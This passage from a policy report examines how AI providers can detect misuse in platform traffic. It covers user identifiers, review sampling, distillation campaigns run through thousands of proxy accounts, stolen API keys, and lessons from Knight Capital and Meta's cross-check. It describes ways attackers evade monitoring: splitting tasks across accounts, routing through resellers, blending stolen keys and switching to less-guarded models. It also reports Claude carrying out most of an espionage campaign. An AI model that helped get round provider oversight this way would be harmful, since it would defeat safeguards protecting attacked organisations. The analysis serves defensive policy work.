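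The provider's rules still apply to the programmer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the end users of products built on Claude, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require both a customer and its users to follow that policy. Under a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if any of its users breaks the rules, so a platform could in principle lose Claude because of one programmer.

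A platform therefore has a good reason to help the provider find the right person, but isn't required to. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises platforms to store an ID with every call, to consider making people sign up, and to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules. Passing user IDs on to Anthropic is optional. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends sending user IDs but doesn't require it, and its *Build with child safety in mind* asks platforms to connect every upload to a user.

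The identifier is a short code that the platform assigns to each end user and includes in all of that user's requests. The platform can make one by hashing the user's email address. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that connects developers to many models and forwards the code to whichever of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta handles the request.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how enforcement changes when an organisation supplies identifiers for its end users. Without them, if an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can delay one end user's answers while it runs more checks, or block that user without affecting the others. For now, it may restrict or block identifiers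 over suspicious biological or chemical activity.

OpenAI decides whom to block, but the platform has to stop that person from opening a new account. OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier, so someone it blocks by mistake would presumably have to ask the platform for a new one.

### One harmful user among 4,000

Suppose one of the invented provider's large customers is a coding platform. Its 80,000 daily tasks come from 4,000 programmers, who send 20 each. One programmer uses 15 of their 20 tasks to build malware. Those 15 tasks are about 0.02% of the platform's traffic but 75% of that programmer's.

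If reviewers read a random sample of one in 1,000 tasks, they will read one of the malware tasks about every 67 days. Eighty reviews that find no harmful tasks rule out a rate of harmful tasks above about 3.7%, but almost 150 of the 4,000 programmers could be sending only harmful tasks without exceeding that rate.

The earlier classifier, with its 1% false positive rate, would flag 13 or 14 of the malware tasks a day, along with about 800 of the platform's harmless tasks, so the malware tasks wouldn't stand out.

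If the provider groups flags by end user, an honest programmer with 20 tasks has about one chance in 23,000 of getting four or more flags in a day. Across the platform, that would happen to one honest programmer about every six days, while the malware writer would get that many almost every day. Reviewers could then read a few of that person's tasks, and the provider could block that person's identifier without cutting off the other 3,999 users.

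The calculation assumes that false flags are unrelated, which is too optimistic. A professional security tester would get many flags every day, so the provider would need a record of which users it had already checked. The malware writer could also open 15 accounts on the platform and send one harmful task from each, so that no single identifier would look suspicious.

### How Cursor handled retention for Fable 5

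A platform's choices also determine which end users leave records. When Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage for Claude Fable 5, Cursor had to decide whose requests would go to the new model. According to Cursor's *Claude Fable 5*, the model is off by default for Enterprise customers and teams that use Privacy Mode, and on for individuals and ordinary teams without Privacy Mode. An administrator can accept the terms for a whole team, and Enterprise administrators can limit the model to certain groups. GitHub (2026) also left Fable 5 off for business customers until an administrator enabled it.

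Cursor's staff confirmed to a customer in *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models* that Anthropic's storage rule covers only requests sent to Fable 5. The rule applies even if programmers use their own API key, the secret code that lets software call a model at the key owner's expense.

The stored records are therefore a poor sample of Cursor's users. They leave out teams whose administrators refused and anyone who prefers another model. Also, when a request trips one of Fable's safeguards, Cursor sends it to Claude Opus, which the storage rule doesn't cover. Anthropic might have a record of the suspicious request but not of what the programmer did next.

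Someone planning misuse can avoid the rule by choosing an older model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one of them, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos model. This is partly because Fable 5 didn't come out until June. But employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to use Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model.

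### Thousands of accounts and a few laboratories

Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, requires many answers. In the campaigns Anthropic described in February 2026, MiniMax collected over 13 million of the roughly 16 million exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types, which made it harder to recognise its campaign as a single operation.

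Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service opened another.

A single request usually looked harmless. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. That prompt becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic linked accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

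Most of these signals come from account records rather than the text of conversations, so a provider could use them even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). For those customers, though, it would lose repeated prompts as a signal.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

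Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, about nine times as many as in all the February cases combined. Alibaba's first pool had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and internet connections that looked like ordinary home connections. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one fraudulent account can serve several operators.

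The table gives the average traffic per account in four of the campaigns, assuming that every account was active every day.

| Operator and period | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 850 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
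| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer than 20 exchanges a day, while the invented provider's small customers each send 20 tasks a day. A rule that singled out busy accounts might catch Alibaba, but it would miss Moonshot.

Moonshot was also a platform with many users, and it secretly forwarded their requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. A reviewer who opened one of these requests could have found an ordinary question from someone who didn't know about the scheme. Punishing that person would have been pointless, and closing one of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would hardly have affected the company.

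A reseller can also put many unrelated people behind one account. Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. If a provider averaged risk over all of the account's traffic, that hour would barely change the result.

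Sometimes reading a whole conversation isn't enough to detect misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps, and they talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play. No individual exchange showed that the apps advertised their service as fully human and charged users to keep talking. The studio got its access through resellers and held many throwaway accounts, so the evidence was spread over many small customers.

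Account counts are therefore a poor measure of how many people misuse a model. For example, Anthropic analyzed cyber misuse using 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, but those accounts could belong to far fewer than 832 attackers.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by agents

Distillation requires many queries, but a serious attack can make up a small share of a provider's total traffic. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group misused Claude Code in September 2025 to attack roughly 30 targets and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while people mainly chose targets and approved important steps. The group's software divided the attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

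Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because its activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, with several operations a second, so investigators could tell that software was doing the work. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It hasn't published the number of accounts.

That pace would be much less revealing in a large automated customer's traffic. The invented provider's large customers each start almost one task a second, all day, and one agent task may involve dozens of calls to the model. Speed is normal for these customers, so the provider would have to look for changes in what the agents do.

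Banning accounts one at a time stops some harm immediately, but it can also warn the operator to move elsewhere, as Alibaba did. Waiting until investigators have found every account would let the attack continue. When people are being hacked, stopping the known accounts first seems right, even if it makes the rest harder to find.

### Stolen keys inside trusted accounts

A thief with a customer's API key doesn't need an account. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, an attacker tricked an AI company's test system into revealing its keys, then used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in four days. In these cases, the thieves took the keys from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's.

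A French-speaking hacktivist built a scanner that searched public software packages for exposed keys, then rotated requests among those keys to blend in with the real owners' traffic. The campaign ran for a month on stolen keys alone, and the hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets.

A provider that shifts reviews away from large customers because they seem trustworthy is also less likely to catch someone who has stolen a large customer's keys. Suppose a thief sends 50 tasks a day for three weeks through one of the invented provider's large customers, or 1,050 tasks among almost 1.7 million. With uniform sampling, there is a 65% chance that a reviewer reads at least one of the thief's tasks. The half-and-half mix lowers the chance to 41%, and the square-root rule lowers it to about 8%.

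The customer may not notice either, because the thief's tasks add only about 0.06% to its bill if they are of ordinary length. The same tasks would more than triple the traffic of a small customer that normally sends 20 a day.

The customer's usual work matters as much as its size. If a stolen key belongs to a company that only sorts support emails, 50 attempts to scan other companies' networks would look very strange, but on a coding platform with thousands of users they could pass for someone's security project. The provider should compare each key's traffic with that key's own past, rather than combining traffic from all of a customer's keys. It could also let customers restrict a key to their own network addresses, although a thief inside the customer's network could get around that.

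### Identity checks

An identity check makes every fake account more expensive. When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that don't. After the February cases, it strengthened checks on the educational, security research and start-up accounts that fraudsters exploited most often.

But identity checks work best against people with little money. If a check adds $10 to the cost of a working fake account, replacing 24,000 accounts would cost an extra $240,000. That would stop most individual scammers, but it is a small expense for a company that trains its own models.

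Criminals also get past the checks. Anthropic investigated one group that automated the verification steps on financial and shopping sites and stored the approved accounts for later. The group also built fake verification pages that sent a victim's details to the real service, so the victim completed a genuine check and the criminals took over the session. A criminal with a stolen API key is using the account of a customer who may already have passed the checks.

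The privacy objection is that honest people have to hand over documents that could leak. Some people, such as journalists or dissidents, have good reasons to stay anonymous, and others have no suitable documents. Checking people only when something looks suspicious reduces this burden, but the provider has to detect it first. A sensible compromise is to ask for more proof as access becomes more dangerous. Anthropic already has verification programmes for customers who want adjusted safeguards for cybersecurity or biology.

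### Limits for each end user

Limits on individual end users work well on platforms, because the provider can act against one person without reading everyone else's work. A platform could cap how many tasks a user can run in a day, or slow down anyone who has been flagged many times. Limits on suspicious activity are better than limits on total use, because a cap of 100 tasks a day would have had no effect on accounts like Moonshot's but would annoy a programmer who runs several agents at once.

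Identifiers that hide names still let the provider follow one person's requests over months. If an identifier is a simple hash of an email address, anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match, so platforms should add a secret to each address before hashing it, or use random codes.

That protection makes it harder to follow an abuser from one platform to another. If Cursor and another platform both send the same plain hash, the provider can see that the same person uses both, but it can't if the platforms use different secrets. Random codes still seem the better default, since most users have done nothing wrong and the platforms could still share information about someone under investigation.

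Identifiers don't cover every kind of traffic. A job that runs every night may have no end user, so the platform needs a separate code for each workflow. OpenAI's identifiers don't carry over automatically between its interfaces, so platforms have to send the same code again each time.

### Linking accounts by behaviour

Linking accounts is the only one of these remedies that directly targets an operator with thousands of accounts. Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, rather than banning them individually. Linking also makes random reviews more useful. In the earlier example, reviewers would catch only about two of a campaign's 100 accounts. If the provider can connect those two to the others, it can close all 100.

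Linking accounts risks grouping people who have nothing to do with each other. The hypothetical provider's 10,010 customers make up about 50 million possible pairs, so a test that wrongly links one pair in a million would produce about 50 false links. Colleagues may share an internet connection, and programmers who copied the same template will send nearly identical prompts. The provider should therefore require several independent signals and have a person check before it closes a large group of accounts.

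Once the provider trusts that a group of accounts is linked, it can count the group as one customer when it divides reviews. A thousand linked accounts with 20 tasks a day each would then count as one customer with 20,000 tasks a day, and reviewers could compare tasks across the group.

To link accounts to one operator, the provider must search payment details, locations and habits across all its customers, most of them honest. Linking is also difficult when an operator buys access through several companies. The proxy networks in the February cases used both Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms. Anthropic shares technical indicators with cloud companies, other laboratories and the authorities. This helps them find the same operators, but it also spreads information about customers who may turn out to be innocent.

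### Duties on platforms

A platform knows who its users are and what they normally do, so it can often investigate with less effort than the provider. The provider could grant access only to platforms that supply user identifiers and have a process for handling abuse, much as stock markets hold brokers responsible for controlling their clients' orders. Anthropic suggests, but does not require, that platforms with more advanced safeguards have people review flagged prompts and restrict users with high violation rates.

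Users would object to another company reading their work. A platform that promises not to keep its users' code would have to change that promise or check each request as it arrives. Monitoring would also be harder for small companies. GitHub already runs its own filters for harmful content, but a start-up with three employees can't staff a review team.

The threat of suspension behind these duties is weak for the largest platforms, because a provider probably wouldn't give up so much revenue over a few bad users. A smaller penalty would be more believable. For example, the provider could review a larger share of the traffic sent without identifiers and charge the platform for the extra reviews. Platforms would then have a reason to send identifiers, but those with strict privacy promises could pay instead.

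Duties have little effect on a platform that was set up to break the rules. Anthropic found that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently so that MiniMax could collect users' conversations for training. Such a company might agree to every duty and then send correctly formatted identifiers for made-up users.

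## Stock-market rules for large automated traders

US stock exchanges have handled concentrated, automated traffic for much longer than AI providers have. The trading firm Jane Street accounted for more than 10% of US share trading in 2025, according to the newsletter Quant Enthusiasts (2026). Each of the invented provider's large customers sends a slightly smaller share, 8% of tasks. WatersTechnology's undated article *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* attributes just over half of US volume to high-frequency trading, in which software places and cancels orders within fractions of a second.

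Some of these firms also pay brokers to send them customers' orders, a practice called payment for order flow. Investment Executive reports a Moody's finding that 27% of US share volume in 2025 involved this practice. One firm's traffic can therefore come from many unrelated investors, much as a coding platform's traffic can come from many unrelated users.

The New York Stock Exchange has now processed over a trillion messages in a single day three times, according to *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026). Nobody could read that many messages. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, instead requires the largest traders to identify themselves and brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. It also requires a record of every order.

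### When a trader has to register

The SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011) introduced Rule 13h-1, which requires traders to register once they trade 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. The monthly thresholds cover steady traders whose activity never comes in bursts large enough to meet the daily ones. For example, someone who trades 1 million shares every day reaches the monthly share threshold after 20 trading days.

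A large trader files a form with the SEC, receives an identification number and gives it to every broker it uses. Schwab's *The Large Trader Rule* explains that brokers record the number and the time of each trade, and must give these records to the SEC on request. Registration helps the SEC quickly identify who was behind a set of trades, but it doesn't limit how much anyone can trade.

The daily threshold of 2 million shares is only about 0.01% of US share trading, which averaged 19.4 billion shares a day in May 2026, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026). For the invented provider, 0.01% of traffic would be 100 tasks a day. That threshold would require all ten large customers to register and none of the 10,000 small ones.

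A trader can't avoid the rule by splitting trades among accounts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Large trader reporting* (2015) combines the trades from every account a person controls, directly or through others, at every broker. If an AI provider did the same, an operator with 100 accounts sending 20 tasks each would have to register. An honest company probably would, but a laboratory using fraudulent accounts wouldn't, so the provider would still have to link those accounts itself.

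Brokers have to watch for customers who should have registered, but they need to count only the trades that go through them. If a trader buys 1.5 million shares through each of two brokers on the same day, it passes the threshold, but neither broker can tell. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) cites an industry group that calls this monitoring ineffective for that reason. An AI provider can't see what a customer buys from its competitors either.

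Fixed thresholds also become outdated. In April 2026 the SEC asked whether it should raise all four of its thresholds fivefold. An AI provider would need to adjust its thresholds more often. If every customer of the invented provider grew ninefold in a year, as spending by Anthropic's existing customers did, the small ones would each send 180 tasks a day and all 10,000 would have to register. A threshold set as a share of total traffic would avoid this problem, but the provider would need to tell customers when they had crossed it.

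### Checks before an order reaches an exchange

A trader can send orders to an exchange under its broker's identifier. Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule that the SEC adopted in 2010, bars the broker from passing these orders through unchecked, even if the trader makes all the trading decisions. The rule also covers orders that the broker places for customers or with its own money.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the required controls. The broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. If a customer has used $9.5 million of a $10 million limit, the system should refuse a further $1 million order. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders with an obviously wrong price or size. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must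 certify that they comply with the rule.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a registered broker that handled about 10% of US share trading. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers.

The servers ran a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The servers still held old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and didn't retest Power Peg.

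In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the new code on seven of its eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth. When the market opened on August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders to exchanges after it had filled the customers' orders.

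Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while filling 212 small customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

Knight had several controls that might have helped.

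| What Knight had | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| A limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It didn't cover these 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |
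| 97 automatic emails, sent before the opening, that mentioned a Power Peg error | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |

Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop tied to the $2 million limit could have acted almost immediately. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. But it had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Such a control would have revealed the fault quickly.

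Knight had no procedures for handling a serious incident, and its technology staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They made the problem worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

Later review would easily have found the error, but only after Knight had lost the money. A random sample of one trade in 1,000 would have included about 4,000 of Knight's. Even a switch like OpenAI's, which takes effect up to 35 seconds after a decision to pause, could have let through up to about 52,000 more trades at Knight's average pace.

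Knight had also assessed its controls against the market-access rule and concluded they were good enough. Its staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Ten months before the disaster, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. If an AI provider asks customers to certify their controls, it may get the same kind of list. A better test would have the customer run a deliberately faulty agent in a safe copy of its systems and show that the controls stop it.

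The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the market-access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of what the error had cost Knight. The risk of losing hundreds of millions of dollars hadn't led Knight to have a second person check its servers, so the risk of a fine probably wouldn't have either. AI customers may have even less reason to be careful, because much of the harm their agents do could fall on other people.

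### One record of every order

When something goes wrong, investigators need to reconstruct who did what across many exchanges. The SEC's *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the old method of piecing this together from separate records as slow and prone to error. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a single database that records each order's creation and any routing, change, cancellation or execution, according to a fee filing in the Federal Register (2026). The SEC called for it in 2012, but the exchanges didn't have it fully running until 2024.

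The CAT costs far more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated running costs of about $56 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million. One reason is higher traffic. The 2016 plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion in 2024. At the 2024 volume, the 2025 budget came to about $1.60 per million records, compared with $3.80 in the 2016 plan. An AI provider's total bill could likewise keep rising even as the cost of storing each task falls.

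The industry has also fought over who should pay for the CAT. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC order on how to fund it, and industry groups challenged the funding model again in March 2026.

The other dispute is about privacy. The American Securities Association, an industry group, calls the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July the association pointed to leaked SEC case files as evidence of the danger. By then the SEC had ended the collection of names, addresses and birth years, and had let the exchanges delete those already in the database. The CAT still gives each customer a code, but regulators have to get names elsewhere, such as from the broker. Brokers have ten business days to answer requests through the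 existing electronic system.

To save money, the SEC has also let the exchanges remove large traders' identification numbers from the CAT. The industry group that criticised brokers' monitoring had suggested using the CAT to find large traders who hadn't registered. Investigators could still add up trading by customer code, but they would need another source to check who had registered.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that control would pass from 29 exchanges and associations to the SEC, and Congress would pay for the system. Brokers would keep reporting nearly the same data. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, supports the change, and the American Securities Association welcomed it. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, so the current arrangement remains in place for now.

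A similar record covering several AI providers could reveal a campaign that no single provider can see, but privacy would be harder to protect. A CAT record is often enough to spot a suspicious pattern without the investor's name, because it still contains the stock, price and time. But a prompt may contain trade secrets or a patient's medical history even after the customer's name is removed. A shared AI record would probably have to leave out the text and keep only things like account codes, times, the number of model calls and the types of tool used.

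### Applying the rules to AI agents

An AI provider could require registration above a certain number of tasks or tokens a day, whichever the customer reaches first. Using both measures would catch customers with a few very long agent runs as well as those with many short requests. When registering, the customer could list the accounts it controls, what its workflows do and which outside systems its agents can reach. It could also name someone who can shut the agents down and is available whenever they are running. In an emergency, the provider should pause the traffic before calling that person, because finding the cause can take too long.

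Limits on speed are the easiest of the pre-trade checks to copy. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists among its lessons a control that halts a system when its behaviour becomes abnormal. One of the invented provider's large customers starts about 56 tasks a minute. A limit of 280 a minute, five times the normal rate, would catch a runaway program within a minute and rarely affect ordinary work. The provider could also cap the model calls in one task. If a software-repair agent usually makes 40 calls, a cap of 1,000 would stop an endless loop without interrupting most difficult repairs.

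Neither limit would catch a thief who sends 50 tasks a day, or an agent that deletes a database with one command. A stock order has a few standard fields, including a price and a quantity, so software can calculate how much money is at risk before the order goes out. An agent's task is open-ended text that can lead to almost any action, so no formula can calculate the most harm it could do. A classifier can estimate the danger, but the one in the earlier example would block about 800 harmless tasks a day from each large customer. A provider might accept that many mistakes to avoid helping someone build biological weapons, but not to stop suspicious login scripts.

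Automatic stops therefore suit things that software can count, such as payments, deleted files or new computers contacted. The provider isn't always in the best position to count them. All of a trader's orders pass through a broker on their way to the exchange, but an agent often acts through software on the customer's own machines. The provider can refuse the next model call, but it can't stop a script already running there, so the customer should build some limits into the tools. For example, a payment tool could refuse to send more than $10,000 an hour.

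Customers also need to know in advance when the provider may stop their traffic. The contract could list the events that allow an immediate pause and name the staff who can order one. It could also let the provider pause a single workflow, so that a fault in a company's invoice checks doesn't shut down its customer support. Some pauses could be dangerous, for instance if a hospital uses the model to sort urgent messages, so such customers should have staff ready to take over.

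## Facebook's separate review system for important accounts

Even if an AI provider lets its staff pause any customer's traffic, they may hesitate to do so for the customers who pay the most. AI companies publish too little for outsiders to check whether this happens. Outsiders have better evidence about Facebook, which ran a separate review system, called cross-check, for accounts it considered important.

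Facebook started cross-check in 2013. *The Wall Street Journal* described it in September 2021, using internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee, and reported that it covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook had set up an independent body, the Oversight Board, to review its content decisions. When it asked the Board to judge its suspension of Donald Trump, it didn't mention cross-check until the Board asked whether Trump's account had been treated differently. In October 2021 the company, which renamed itself Meta that month, asked the Board to examine cross-check.

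Facebook's *Policy Advisory Opinion Request* (2021) reports about 550,000 listed users and organisations on October 1. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* reports about 660,000 on October 16. The lists included politicians, journalists, publishers, human rights defenders and "advertisers of high value", whom Meta listed "to protect revenue". Until September 2020, most employees could add a name.

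### Up to five reviews before removal

When software or a reviewer found that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Facebook usually removed it or put a warning over it. A listed account's post stayed up while it went through more reviews. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, sets out the full sequence:

1. Software or a reviewer finds that the post breaks the rules.
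2. A regional team with local knowledge checks it.
3. A specialist team checks it again and can make exceptions, for example for newsworthy posts. This is the first team that can remove it.
4. The specialists may consult policy, legal and communications staff.
5. In rare cases, senior executives decide.

If any later reviewer cleared the post, the process ended and the post stayed up. This favours the account even if every reviewer is honest. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a harmful post, the chance of removal is 81% (0.9²) with two further reviews and about 66% with four.

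The process was also slow. Meta told the Board that a final decision took more than five days on average, about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Serious posts could wait too, although Meta said less serious ones waited longest. When the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, they stayed up for more than a day and drew 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. The normal penalty was to disable the account, but Meta only removed the posts. It later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games on Facebook.

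Until May 2021, Facebook also warned some listed users about posts that seemed to break the rules and gave them 12 to 48 hours to delete the posts without a penalty.

### Meta's case for a second look

Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily. A mistake about a prominent account also affects its followers, and can silence a journalist in a war zone or an official during a disaster.

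The extra reviews prevented many mistakes. Depending on the period, reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of the listed accounts' flagged posts. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, told the Board that a system like cross-check was valuable and arguably necessary, though it wanted far more transparency.

AI providers have the same problem. If a provider cut off a coding platform after one false alert, thousands of programmers could lose their tool.

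But a costly mistake doesn't justify a more lenient threshold. Suppose that wrongly stopping a customer costs C, that failing to stop a harmful one costs H, and that p is the probability that the customer is causing harm. The provider should stop the customer when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + H)

A customer with 4,000 times the traffic may lose 4,000 times as much from a mistaken stop (C) and, if its whole operation is harmful, may do 4,000 times the damage (H). C and H then grow in proportion, so the threshold for stopping the customer stays the same. But a correct decision is worth much more, so the provider has good reason to review a large customer's case more carefully. If only a few of the customer's tasks are harmful, H is small compared with C, and the provider should stop the end user or workflow responsible rather than the whole customer.

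### The Oversight Board's objections

The Board accepted that Meta needed a way to catch mistakes, but objected to who benefited. In 2021 Meta had added a second kind of cross-check that let software select any user's post for extra review. Reviewers cleared about 70–80% of these posts, so most of the original decisions had been wrong. But reviewers handled listed accounts first, and when they didn't reach an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta applied the original decision. Meta was probably removing many harmless posts because its reviewers were busy with the listed accounts.

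The Board also concluded that business concerns had shaped the system more than human rights had. Meta chose which businesses to list partly by how much they spent or how much revenue they generated. It also considered how senior the executive dealing with a mistake would have to be. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but produced 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists. Revenue per user there was about 12 times as high as in Asia-Pacific.

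Meta mainly measured success by the share of flagged posts that reviewers cleared, and it gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether those decisions were right. A reviewer who cleared a harmful post to avoid upsetting an advertiser would have made the system look more successful. Meta also had no reliable data comparing the penalties for listed and unlisted accounts.

The Board would have let Meta keep business partners on its list, but wanted it to drop those that often broke the rules. It also wanted Meta to hide or remove posts flagged for the most serious violations while reviewers checked them. An AI provider could likewise pause a suspicious workflow before reviewing it. A workflow that runs 20,000 tasks a day would run 100,000 more during a five-day review, but at most about 830 if the provider paused it within an hour.

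### What Meta changed

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out 11 fully and 15 partly, declined five, and said it would study one. It promised to clear the backlog and to separate business interests from human rights cases where possible. It refused to mark listed accounts publicly because it thought this would attract attackers. It also declined to publish how many views rule-breaking posts got while they waited for review.

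The Oversight Board has since reported that Meta cleared the backlogs and cut its list of accounts exempt from certain enforcement by more than half. In March 2025, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the teams running cross-check asked the Board how to extend it to more users. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* describes work to make better use of a system that sends the same case to several reviewers and takes a majority vote. A majority vote avoids the bias that arises when any one reviewer can clear a post.

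Complaints about Meta's enforcement have continued. In June, Bell's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (2026) reported that Meta's Oversight Board had "due process concerns" about account bans. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reported that in October the Board told Meta to enforce its rules more openly and consistently around elections, because Meta had mishandled several Brazilian and US political accounts.

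### Higher limits for bigger advertisers

Meta's treatment of advertisers is separate from cross-check and more closely resembles an AI provider's treatment of paying customers. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints articles based on Meta's internal documents. According to one document, Meta didn't block a small advertiser until it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times. Other documents described "High Value Accounts" that could collect more than 500 strikes without losing access.

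The gap between eight strikes and 500 may be smaller than it looks, because a company that runs 1,000 times as many ads will get more false flags, and its 500 strikes could be a lower rate per ad. A provider that closed every account after eight flags would shut down all its large customers within minutes, since its classifier wrongly flags about 800 tasks a day from each of them. But if each strike is a confirmed fraud, 500 strikes mean far more victims than eight, however many honest ads the company also runs.

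In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. That year, Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that had been bringing in $67 million a month. Losing that income for six months would cost about $400 million, so either the limit was flexible or Meta calculated the loss differently.

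Fortune (2025) reports that when enforcement staff proposed closing fraudulent accounts, Meta sought assurance that its growth teams wouldn't object "given the revenue impact". In China, a special team cut banned ads from 19% of Meta's advertising revenue there to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

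### When one client pays much of an auditor's fees

Company auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies whose accounts they check also pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an internal accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Soon after the partners decided to keep Enron, Andersen took him off its Enron work, following a complaint from Enron. Enron collapsed that December, and Andersen's audit business collapsed in 2002.

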